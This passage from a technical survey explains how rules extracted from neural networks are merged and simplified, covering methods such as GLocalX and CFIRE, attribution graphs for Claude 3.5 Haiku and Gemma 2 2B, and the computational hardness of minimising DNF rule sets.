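Two rules can also conflict when each is right most of the time. Suppose a network has classified 1,000 loan applicants and the local method produced two rules. The age rule is "if age is at most 25, refuse", and the income rule is "if income exceeds 50,000, grant".

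| age | income | applicants | refused by the network | granted by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 25 | at most 50,000 | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| at most 25 | above 50,000 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| above 25 | above 50,000 | 280 | 4 | 276 |
| above 25 | at most 50,000 | 520 | 400 | 120 |

The age rule agrees with the network on 186 of the 200 people it covers, or 93 per cent. The income rule agrees on 290 of 300, or about 97 per cent. But for the 20 young people with high incomes, the two rules give opposite answers. There are several ways to settle this:

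| method | answer for the 20 applicants | agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| put the age rule first | refuse | 6 of 20 |
| put the income rule first | grant | 14 of 20 |
| let the more accurate rule decide | grant | 14 of 20 |
| count one vote for each rule | tie | none without a tie-break |
| weight each vote by the rule's accuracy | grant | 14 of 20 |
| limit the age rule to incomes of at most 50,000 | grant | 14 of 20 |
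| query the network about this group and write new rules | depends on the applicant | up to 20 of 20 |

Limiting the age rule has the same effect here as giving the income rule priority, but it leaves two rules that a reader can quote separately. New rules can match the network more closely than either method. If the network grants loans to the young high earners with permanent jobs and refuses the other six, adding a condition on employment reproduces all 20 answers but makes the rule set longer.

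Voting has a weakness with local rules. In *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024) let every rule that covers an input vote, weighted by its quality. That works well if the rules are reasonably distinct. But if somebody has explained 30 young applicants and only five high earners, the set may contain 30 near-copies of the age rule, which together will outvote the income rule, so the outcome depends on which applicants were explained.

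Gaps in coverage can matter more than clashes between rules. Neither rule covers the 520 older applicants with lower incomes. If the default is to refuse, the rule set gives the wrong answer for 120 of them, which lowers overall agreement by 12 percentage points. The choice between the methods in the table changes agreement by at most 1.4 points, from 86.2 to 87.6 per cent.

### Merging similar rules step by step

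Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, propose building a global description entirely from local rules. They assume that the boundary between answers is usually simple near any input, and that similar inputs usually have similar explanations. They argue that a model with complicated boundaries around every example would be overfitting its training data. This is plausible for typical inputs, but the robot arm example shows that inputs near the boundary may need very narrow rules.

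Their method repeatedly replaces the two most similar rules with a more general rule that covers both, until one rule is left. The merges form a tree, with the local rules at the bottom and the most general rule at the top. Cutting the tree at different heights gives rule sets of different sizes, and the method chooses the cut that best balances fidelity against the number of rules.

Generalising adds cases that neither original rule covered. Pedreschi and colleagues give an example with two rules for refusing credit. One applies if the credit balance is at most 200 and the checking balance is at most 300, and the other swaps the two limits. The simplest rule that covers both requires each balance to be at most 300, but it also applies to someone with 300 in each account, whom neither original rule covered. They suggest a more expressive rule that also requires the two balances to add up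 to no more than 500. This excludes half of the added region, but the reader has to interpret a condition on a sum.

The similarity between two rules is the number of records covered by both, divided by the number covered by at least one. If the rules cover 60 and 50 records and share 40, their similarity is 40/70, or 0.57. By this measure, a rule for ages 20 to 25 and a rule for ages 26 to 30 have a similarity of zero, even if they have the same conclusion and would combine into a simple rule for ages 20 to 30.

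In a first test, Pedreschi and colleagues applied the method to a random forest trained on records of more than 10,000 criminal defendants. Merging reduced about 600 local rules to about 50, with fidelity comparable to that of the unmerged rules and of a decision tree learned from the whole training set. They present this result as preliminary, and the model was not a neural network.

Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, turned the idea into a fuller algorithm. It works with small rule sets instead of single rules:

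1. Treat each local rule as a rule set with one member.
2. Sort all pairs of rule sets by how much their coverage overlaps.
3. Draw a random batch of data, and use it to merge the most similar pair.
4. Keep the merged set if its score is at least as good as the score of the two original sets side by side. Otherwise, try the next pair.
5. Repeat until no merge helps or only one rule set is left.
6. Remove the rules with the lowest fidelity, separately for each answer.

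Step 2 ignores the rules' conclusions when measuring similarity, so the most similar pair may be two rules that cover the same people but have opposite conclusions. Merging therefore has to join rules with the same conclusion into more general ones, as in the credit example, and narrow one rule where two with different conclusions overlap, as when we limited the age rule to lower incomes.

The score in step 4 is the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises both poor fit and complexity. In its usual form, lower is better, and each parameter adds the natural logarithm of the number of records to the score. If we count each rule as one parameter, a rule adds about 9.2 with 10,000 records. For a rule set that is right 95 per cent of the time, one more error adds roughly 5.9, so an extra rule is worth keeping if it prevents at least two errors. GLocalX can therefore stop with many rules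 still in the set, which is why the final filter matters.

Setzu and colleagues report that the merged sets are small, accurately reproduce the behavior of several kinds of model, and are competitive with methods that learn a global description directly. They also tested the algorithm with only a few local rules and with no access to the original data. These cases arise when a company keeps its data private but has to give explanations to individual customers.

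### Grouping inputs by the features that matter

Kozielski and colleagues point out that a rule set can give the same answers as a model while relying on different features. CFIRE, which Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) introduced in *CFIRE*, tries to prevent this by taking its features from local explanations. It doesn't need local rules. It uses explanations that give each feature a weight for its influence on one answer, such as those produced by the popular methods LIME and SHAP. For each possible answer, it does the following:

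1. Take the inputs to which the network gives this answer, and explain each one.
2. Mark a feature as important for an input if it has more than 1 per cent of the total weight.
3. Find sets of features that are important together for at least 1 per cent of these inputs.
4. For each set, draw the smallest box around the inputs for which all its features are important. If the box also contains inputs with other answers, use a decision tree to divide it into smaller boxes.
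5. Choose the box that covers the most inputs, then the box that covers the most of the remaining ones, and so on until all are covered.

Step 3 could produce an enormous number of sets, because every subset of a frequent set is also frequent. CFIRE keeps only closed sets, which can't gain another feature without applying to fewer inputs. If age is important whenever income and savings both are, CFIRE keeps the set of all three and drops the pair. In an example from Müller and colleagues with six inputs and five features, this reduces 19 sets to seven without losing information.

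CFIRE's boxes have limits on both sides and never extend beyond the inputs that produced them. This avoids rules like "if x1 exceeds 0.4", which apply far from where anyone tested them, but it tends to leave some inputs outside every box. Boxes for different answers can also overlap. In a rule set for predicting blood donation, one rule predicts "no" if the donor's total donated amount is between 250 and 4,250. Another predicts "yes" if the amount is between 1,250 and 8,500 and the time since the last donation is between 1 and 4. A donor with an amount of 2,000 and a time of 3 satisfies both. CFIRE then uses the more accurate rule. Müller and colleagues suggest that it could also warn the user that the answer is uncertain.

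The tests of CFIRE used 14 data sets, with 50 neural networks for each, and compared it with two versions of Anchors, one limited to about as many rules as CFIRE and one with no limit. The F1 score in the table, which is 1 at best, combines precision (how often the rules match the network when they apply) with how many inputs the rules cover.

| data set | CFIRE rules | CFIRE F1 | limited Anchors F1 | unlimited Anchors rules | unlimited Anchors F1 |
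|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood donation | 4.4 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 5.6 | 0.90 |
| home-equity credit | 14.0 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 68.5 | 0.89 |
| spam | 9.2 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 21.7 | 0.76 |
| dry beans | 34.5 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 64.0 | 0.87 |
| wine | 4.3 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 10.4 | 0.87 |
| vehicle outlines | 19.5 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 36.6 | 0.61 |

CFIRE did better than Anchors on 13 of the 14 data sets when Anchors was limited to a similar number of rules. Without that limit, Anchors had a higher F1 score on eight, but usually needed many more rules. On the credit data, it needed almost five times as many for a gain of 0.03. A third method, CEGA, also looks for features that are important together, but limits each set to three features. It can handle only data sets with two possible answers, and it scored between 0.09 and 0.57 on the seven of that kind. CFIRE was also much faster than Anchors on most data sets.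 On the spam data, CFIRE took about three minutes and Anchors took more than two hours.

CFIRE's tight boxes left out many inputs in the wine data, where its precision was 0.85 but its F1 score was only 0.66. Müller and colleagues propose generating extra inputs and querying the network about them, as Anchors does.

The rules also depend heavily on the method used to explain single inputs. For one blood-donation network, LIME explanations led to the two rules above. Integrated Gradients led to a rule that predicts "no" from the time since the last donation and the time since the first, and a rule that predicts "yes" for amounts between 4,625 and 8,500. The F1 scores were almost identical, at 0.899 and 0.895. The first set suggests that a recent donation makes the network answer "yes", but the second uses the time since the last donation only in its rule for "no". CFIRE normally tries three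 explanation methods and keeps the most accurate rule set, but a difference this small is a weak reason to prefer one account of the network to the other.

### When to start from single inputs

Direct comparisons with a single global model are scarce. Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE's local trees with one tree trained on all the test inputs, averaging over several kinds of classifier. On the data about defendants, the local trees matched the classifier's answer for the input being explained 94.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.2 per cent for the global tree. On the German credit data, the figures were 92.5 and 88.0 per cent. The local trees were also shallower, with a depth of about 5 instead of 12 on the first data set. But LORE builds a new tree for every input, or about 2,000 trees for the defendants in the test set. The comparison shows that a local rule explains one decision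 better, but not that merging 2,000 local rules would give a better description of the classifier.

Müller and colleagues compared CFIRE only with other methods that build on local explanations, so we can't tell from their results whether it would beat a decision tree trained on the same answers. The test by Pedreschi and colleagues is closer to that question, and the merged rules had an advantage in number but not in fidelity.

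A single decision tree is therefore still the sensible first attempt at an overview. Starting from single inputs makes more sense if that tree is too large or inaccurate, if local explanations already exist and the data aren't available, or if only a certain group of inputs matters. The two approaches also tend to produce different kinds of rule. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) gives an example of each for a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Both rules use working hours, but the global rule otherwise uses age and a capital gain above about 7,000, while the local rule uses marriage, education and occupation.

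Local rules can also reveal unusual behaviour in a small group that a global tree would treat as noise, but merging the rules can hide it again. CFIRE ignores any set of features that is important for less than 1 per cent of the inputs with a given answer, and GLocalX's final filter keeps only a limited number of rules for each answer. So anyone looking for rare exceptions should examine the local rules before merging them.

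## Merging explanations of single prompts in language models

A rule about a loan applicant can list a few numbers, but the input to a language model is a whole text, and a box around one text would cover little of interest. Researchers therefore use a diagram called an attribution graph to describe what happens inside the model on a single prompt. Barez and colleagues see a similar aim in work from the 1990s that turned recurrent networks into finite automata, machines with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them.

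Like a local rule, an attribution graph is a partial explanation. But a local rule has a premise that defines which inputs it covers, whereas a graph describes one prompt and includes no condition for applying it to others. Anyone who wants to merge graphs has to supply that condition.

### Building the graph

The graph describes a more readable copy of the model, built from learned features. To build this copy, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but, unlike features in the transcoders described earlier, can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one.

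This shortens the description. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced these steps to features in the first layer. But if the model does go through those steps, the copy no longer works the way the model does.

The copy is too inaccurate to use by itself. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, with 10 million features, replaces the MLP layers, the most likely next token stays the same in only half of the test cases. The test used tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy for each prompt. They add whatever the features fail to reproduce as constants, which appear in the graph as error nodes. They also freeze the normalisation factors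 and the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from each earlier one. The corrected copy gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the copy and the model reach the output by the same steps.

With these values frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum, and each term becomes an edge of the graph. An edge's size is the strength of the source feature multiplied by a weight. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a forerunner from 2024, traced such contributions backwards one path at a time.

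Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2.0. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error node 0.8, the total is 4.0, and the three sources supply 50, 30 and 20 per cent of it. Suppose also that the word "Dallas" supplies 75 per cent of the input to "Texas", with errors supplying the rest, and that the word "capital" supplies all the input to "say a capital". The replacement score is the share of the input to "say Austin" that the words of the prompt account for, which is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 67.5 per cent. A more lenient measure, the completeness score, averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, giving influential nodes more weight. Here it is 82 per cent.

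Real graphs are far larger. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, about 235 features are active for each token, so a ten-token prompt has roughly 2,350. The edges can run into the millions. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 edges. For one prompt, which asks the model to finish an acronym, different pruning thresholds gave these results:

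| nodes kept | completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default threshold) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the last step is to group similar features by hand into labelled nodes called supernodes. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the three features form one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

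### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They read texts that activate each feature, named the features and sorted them into groups. The final diagram has four main connections:

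- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promote "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features.
- "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly, without going through "Texas".

Merging these by substitution would give "if the prompt mentions Dallas and asks for the capital of its state, answer Austin". This rule is correct, but a reader could have written it by looking at the prompt and the answer. Substitution removes "Texas", the only step that wasn't obvious beforehand. For language models, merging is therefore useful when it combines explanations across prompts and keeps the intermediate steps.

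To check the diagram, Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features in the real model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led to completions that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a second graph, built for a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests a rule with a wider premise, in which the model finds the state that contains the city and then names that state's capital. But a person had to notice that "Texas" in one graph and "California" in the other play the same role.

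In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) describe a graph for almost the same prompt in Google's Gemma 2 2B. It has 1,182 features after a first selection by influence. A published diagram made by hand uses 21 of them, in five groups. The diagram's completeness score is 0.70. Its replacement score is 0.30, which means that 70 per cent of the influence on the answer does not trace back to the prompt through those 21 features.

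Errors take up a substantial part of a graph even before a person simplifies it. One graph for the 18-layer model had a replacement score of 0.61, meaning that 39 per cent of the influence started at error nodes. The proportion can be much higher for unusual text. When a user asked Haiku for malware in deliberately garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace why the model refused.

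Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter. The published graphs are therefore a biased sample of what the model does, and an explanation merged from them would have the same bias.

### Why graphs for different prompts don't add up

A mechanism may use different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. If each of several "say during" features is active on three of the twelve prompts and contributes 2.0 there, each contributes only 0.5 on average. Averaging the graphs would then show several weak causes instead of one strong one. Larger transcoders make this worse, because their features are more specific. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the number of features two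 graphs share is therefore only a lower limit on how much their mechanisms have in common.

Frozen attention causes a different problem. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, explains that the connection between two transcoder features is the same for every input if it runs only through MLP layers. Attention, however, varies with the prompt. If an attention head gives the word "Texas" a weight of 0.9 in one text and 0.1 in another, the edge through that head is nine times as strong in the first graph for the same feature strength, and neither graph shows why the weight changed.

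Sometimes the whole explanation lies in why the model attends where it does. Haiku continues the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph only connects the second "Sally" to the first. A useful rule would be "if the current word appeared earlier, repeat the word that followed it", but its premise concerns where the model attends, which the graph doesn't explain. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in front of 1945 but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

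Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) responded in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* with a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to the graph. This makes the description considerably larger, because how strongly one position attends to another depends on pairs of features, one at each position. With 235 active features at each position, there are 55,225 pairs for a single head and a single pair of positions.

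The fixed weights between features, called global weights, can be read without any prompts, and they describe the copy's behaviour on every input, apart from the part that attention carries. However, the features share a crowded residual stream, so some weights arise merely because the features' directions overlap. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest weights of a feature that promotes names of games, and many led to features with no apparent connection to games. In a larger sample, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Such weights are interference and probably never affect an answer.

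One remedy is to multiply each weight by the source feature's average strength when the target is active, counting cases more heavily when the target is stronger. The following invented figures show what this does to four sources of a "say a game name" feature:

| source feature | weight | average strength when the target is active | adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| chess | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| unrelated, never active with the target | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
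| ordinary English prose | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |
| a feature that switches the target off | −5.0 | 0 | 0 |

The adjustment removes the unrelated feature, as intended, but it also ranks ordinary prose above chess merely because prose is common, and it deletes the feature that switches the target off. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with tiny weights had large adjusted weights, and that the method handles inhibition poorly. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features that are active by default, so merged rules without inhibition would leave out the reason the model answers at all.

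### Merging within a narrow task

Global weights are easier to read if we keep only the features relevant to one task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, using all 10,000 problems of adding two numbers from 0 to 99. They could plot exactly when each feature is active, which isn't possible for ordinary text.

They began with the graph for 36 + 59 in Haiku. Some features represent the approximate size of the two numbers and lead to features for a sum of around 92. Others represent the last digits, 6 and 9, and lead to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Together, these sum features give 95. "Lookup" features, such as one for a last digit of 6 plus a last digit of 9, lie between the digits and the sum.

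The lookup step is unavoidable for the same reason that no single threshold unit can compute exclusive-or. If a feature adds a contribution from each number, its combined input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 equals its combined input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't represent "the sum is 5".

The global weights extend this graph to other problems. Features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from the lookup feature for 6 and 9, the one for 7 and 8, and so on. This is a merged rule in disjunctive normal form. Written in full, it would be "the answer ends in 5 if the last digits are 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, or 7 and 8". The graph for 36 + 59 contains only one of these five alternatives, 6 and 9.

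The addition network has 2,931 features in the 18-layer model, which solves 98.6 per cent of these problems. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret most of the connections in the networks they drew. But their interventions tested the steps for 36 + 59 and don't establish how often the whole network would give the model's answer. The result also depended on an unusually orderly task. Outside addition, they had some success with refusals, where features for several specific kinds of harm feed into general "harmful request" features, but they found most global connections hard to understand.

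### Grouping features automatically

An experienced researcher takes about two hours to read one graph, according to Birardi and Paulo. Many projects still depend on reading graphs by hand. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, human experts derive the final circuit from each prompt's graph.

Birardi and Paulo replace the expert with fixed rules. For each prompt, a language model writes four or five related ones, and the method measures every feature on all of them. One feature of Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect the word "is" in the Dallas prompt. On the related prompts, it also peaked on "the" and "as", each time just before the word "capital", so the method named it "say capital". If a feature always peaks on the same content word, the method names it after that word. It groups features that have the same name and role.

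For the Dallas prompt, this put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight groups, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. Both scores are higher than those of the diagram made by hand, but the eight groups contain nearly 22 times as many features, and keeping more features tends to raise both scores.

The more informative test swaps groups between graphs, as in the change from Texas to California. For each pair of prompts in a task, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the labelled features of the first prompt, amplified the matching features of the second, and checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. As a control, they repeated the swap with the same number of random features in each layer.

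| task | pairs | successful swaps, labelled groups | successful swaps, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| first name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Changing random features almost never redirects the answer, so the names describe something real in the model. But these results are best cases, because Birardi and Paulo tried up to seven combinations of groups for each pair, adjusted the strength when the first attempt failed, and counted a success if any combination worked. Changing the city, state and capital groups together was the best choice for only 15 per cent of the pairs of states. The four tasks also have the same form, two steps of factual recall, and Birardi and Paulo didn't measure how much the results depend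 on the thresholds they chose.

The method shows which groups in 50 separate graphs correspond to one another, which is part of what merging requires, but it does not merge the graphs. Its output is still one labelled graph for each state, so a reader who wants the general rule has to write it.

### Rules for attention

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) starts from rules instead of graphs. It defines several forms of rule about attention, extracts such rules from a language model and measures how well they approximate the features of its attention layers. Relatively simple rules approximated some features reasonably well, but other features were hard to capture concisely. The paper leaves larger parts of the model's computation to future work.

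These rules are closer than an attribution graph to the rule sets of earlier sections, because each has a premise and can apply to a text nobody has examined. But each rule describes a single feature, so it is a fragment, like a rule about a hidden unit. Explaining an answer would still require merging the rules through the layers, and nothing suggests that their number would grow more slowly than in a small classifier.

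### Are the labels findings?

All these diagrams depend on names or thresholds that people chose. Lindsey and colleagues describe theirs as "subjectively determined simplifications", and Barez and colleagues list "Interpretation vs. Truth" among the field's open problems.

The best argument that the labels are findings is that they led to correct predictions. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their names and groups before they measured the effects of changing the groups. If the "Texas" group had stood for something else, replacing it with "California" would probably not have produced "Sacramento". Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more broadly, by removing every feature in turn on 20 prompts. They compared one feature's influence on another, as calculated from the graph, with how much the second feature changed in the real model when they removed the first. The rank correlation was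 0.72.

Some of the interventions, however, could hardly have failed. With attention frozen, changing a feature almost automatically changes the features it feeds directly, as the graph predicts. Only effects further along, especially on the answer, test whether the real model works like the copy, and the copy is less reliable there. One layer after a change, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

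Suppressing an answer is also weak evidence. In three of Birardi and Paulo's four tasks, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. But the labelled groups, unlike the random features, could produce a particular new answer.

The names researchers give to features and groups of features can also be partly wrong and still seem to fit. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next where the feature was active in the texts they read. Their "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. In the addition problem, suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 should then have given 92, as if the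 model had added 6 and 6, but it answered 91.

Birardi and Paulo's results also cast doubt on the boundaries of the groups. When they redirected 49 other states' prompts towards Austin, the automatic groups for the Dallas prompt succeeded 40 times and the much smaller groups made by hand succeeded 38 times. In both cases the automatic method supplied the other state's groups, because nobody had labelled those graphs. Since two quite different groupings did almost equally well, the test can't determine which features belong to "Texas". It supports only the more limited claim that both sets contain enough of the right features to change the answer.

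The difference between an effect and its interpretation matters most when the label is a word like "planning". Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, and changing them there changed the ending. The researchers concluded that the model plans its rhymes. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tests this result on open models, says the evidence for planning depends on two claims, one of which is that such features are active before the line begins. The original evidence for that claim was mixed. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a feature for a different word made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time, but the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems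 they examined. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other half, or the model didn't plan there.

Other models may not rhyme in this way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested Qwen-3, a family of open models, on 985 opening lines. The models often completed the couplet with a correct rhyme but showed little sign of planning it. The same rule about inputs and outputs, "end the line with a rhyme", would describe both their second lines and Haiku's, even though the steps inside the models differ, as they did in the two exclusive-or networks.

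## Shrinking the merged rules to a readable size

Merging produces many rules that repeat one another, contradict themselves or describe inputs that never occur. Deleting these is easy and can make the list several times shorter. But some functions can't be written as a short list of rules, however carefully we simplify them.

### Five reductions

Suppose a network decides which parcels a depot should open for inspection. Its inputs are the parcel's weight, whether it is going abroad, whether it is fragile and whether it has a customs form. After merging, eight rules have the conclusion "inspect", and the default is not to inspect:

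1. abroad, above 20 kg, at most 10 kg
2. fragile, not fragile, above 10 kg
3. abroad, above 10 kg, at most 20 kg
4. abroad, above 20 kg
5. abroad, above 20 kg, fragile
6. not abroad, customs form, fragile
7. customs form, fragile, at most 10 kg
8. not abroad, fragile, above 25 kg

We also know that parcels have a customs form if they are going abroad and not otherwise.

| step | effect | rules left | conditions left |
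|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 8 | 23 |
| delete contradictions | rules 1 and 2 go | 6 | 17 |
| delete rules contained in others | rule 5 goes, because rule 4 covers all its cases | 5 | 14 |
| use known constraints | rule 6 goes, and "customs form" in rule 7 becomes "abroad" | 4 | 11 |
| join adjacent intervals | rules 3 and 4 become "abroad, above 10 kg", and rule 7 loses its weight limit | 3 | 7 |
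| drop rare rules | rule 8 goes | 2 | 4 |

We can drop the weight limit from rule 7 because the joined rule already covers every heavier parcel going abroad. The two remaining rules are "abroad and above 10 kg" and "abroad and fragile". One pass through the steps may not be enough. If the list had also contained "customs form, above 20 kg", we would have had to replace "customs form" with "abroad" before we could see that rule 4 covers it.

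Deleting contradictions, deleting contained rules and joining intervals never change an answer. Simplifying with a constraint can change the answer for inputs that break it, such as a domestic parcel with a customs form attached by mistake. This simplification can also hide which input the network relies on, as replacing commission with salary would have done in the example from *NeuroRule* (1995).

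Dropping a rare rule lowers fidelity, so the loss should appear next to the rules. Suppose the depot has handled 1,000 parcels and rule 8 was the only rule that applied to six of them. Without it, fidelity on the 1,000 parcels falls from 100 to 99.4 per cent. The drop is small, but the shorter list wrongly implies that the network never picks a domestic parcel. A note that the network also picks a few heavy, fragile domestic parcels would prevent the misunderstanding.

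We can choose how much fidelity to give up for a shorter list. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) makes this choice explicit with a number β, which sets how heavily a rule's complexity counts against it. The method picks the most accurate rule, however long, when β is 0, and a trivial rule when β is large enough. In the parcel example, dropping rule 8 removes three conditions and lowers fidelity by 0.6 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if we would give up more than 0.2 points to remove one condition.

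### When there is one smallest rule set

Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, asked when such reductions lead to a single best result. They start with what they call the naive approach, which tries every combination of two-valued inputs and writes one rule for each case in which an output is on. They remark that the resulting rules are usually as hard to understand as the network itself. Every rule mentions every input, so the list just repeats the table of answers row by row and doesn't show which inputs matter.

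Lehmann and colleagues trained one network on invented data about the Loch Ness monster, with the same five properties as inputs and outputs. The naive approach produced 72 rules with five conditions each. Reduction left five rules with one condition each, such as "if Nessie is a dragon, then she is a tourist attraction". These were the rules they had used to generate the data.

Their main theorem concerns rules without negation, in which every condition requires some input to be on. If such rules can describe a network's behaviour exactly, there is only one such rule set in which no condition appears twice in a premise and no rule contains another, and it is also the smallest. To find it, the method goes through the input combinations from those with the fewest inputs on to those with the most, and adds a rule only if no earlier rule covers the case. For an output that is on when at least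 two of A, B and C are on, it adds nothing for the single inputs, then adds "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C". It adds nothing for all three together because the existing rules cover that case.

All three rules are necessary. When only A and B are on, a rule without negation can cover the input only by requiring A, B or both. A rule that required only A would be wrong when only A is on, and the same goes for B, so the rule must be "A and B".

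The theorem also applies to any single threshold unit, even one with negative weights. If we replace each negatively weighted input with its negation, as Liu and colleagues do, turning on an input can never turn the unit off. The three rules for Craven and Shavlik's five-input unit are therefore its only smallest rule set. A smallest rule set can still be long, and the one for the 10-of-20 unit has 184,756 conjunctions.

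Behind a hidden layer, the same input may help to turn the output on in some cases and off in others, as in exclusive-or. Rules then need negation, and the theorem fails. Lehmann and colleagues give a counterexample with three inputs, p, q and r. Two rules are necessary: "p and r are both on" and "p and r are both off". One more case remains, with p off and both q and r on. Either of these rules covers it without giving a wrong answer elsewhere:

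- If p is off and q is on, the output is on.
- If q and r are both on, the output is on.

Both choices give an exact set of three rules with two conditions each, and no smaller set exists. With one set, q appears to matter when p is off, and with the other, when r is on. Two people could therefore publish different descriptions of the same network that are both exact and as short as possible.

If a list contains both of the optional rules, comparing rules in pairs won't show that one of them is unnecessary, because neither contains the other. The rule "q and r" is redundant only because two other rules together cover all its cases. "p and r" covers those with p on, and "p off and q on" covers those with p off.

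Building the list from scratch can also produce more rules than necessary. Lehmann and colleagues tried a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most uncovered cases. On a function of four inputs, it produced either five rules with 14 conditions or six rules with 17 conditions, depending only on how it broke ties.

### How hard it is to find the shortest list

A rule set in DNF has an equivalent DNF of at most a given size if some rule set within that size agrees with it on every possible input. Questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some easily checked condition holds?" make up a class called Σ₂ᵖ. It includes the better-known class NP, whose questions lack the "for every y" part. *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009) cites a 2001 proof by Umans that deciding whether such a DNF exists is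 Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A fast method for this problem would therefore give a fast method for every question in the class, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Dick and Umans show that even getting close to the shortest DNF is hard. If n is the size of the original DNF, then for any ε above 0, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to come within a factor of n^(1/3−ε) of the fewest possible conditions, and the same holds for the fewest possible rules. If n is a million, n^(1/3) is 100, but the theorem is about growth as n increases and doesn't give a limit for any particular list. It is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate the smallest equivalent subset of the existing rules within a factor of n^(1/2−ε).

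In one version of the subset problem, every input affects the answer and the aim is to keep as few conditions as possible. For this version, they show that a method that can call on a solver for NP problems can get within a factor of about √n of the shortest list, where n is the number of conditions in the original. If there are at least √n inputs, the method returns the original list unchanged. Any equivalent rule set has to mention each input at least once, so the original is already at most √n times as long as the shortest. For example, a list with 10,000 conditions on 100 inputs would come back unchanged, with a guarantee that it is at most 100 times as long as the shortest.

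The problem becomes NP-complete if we start from a complete table of the function's outputs. Feldman's *Hardness of Approximate Two-level Logic Minimization and PAC Learning with Membership Queries* traces this version to Quine in 1952 and the proof to Masek in 1979. *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, by Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues, gives a simpler proof. But the difficulty is measured against the size of the table, which has more than a billion rows for 30 two-valued inputs.

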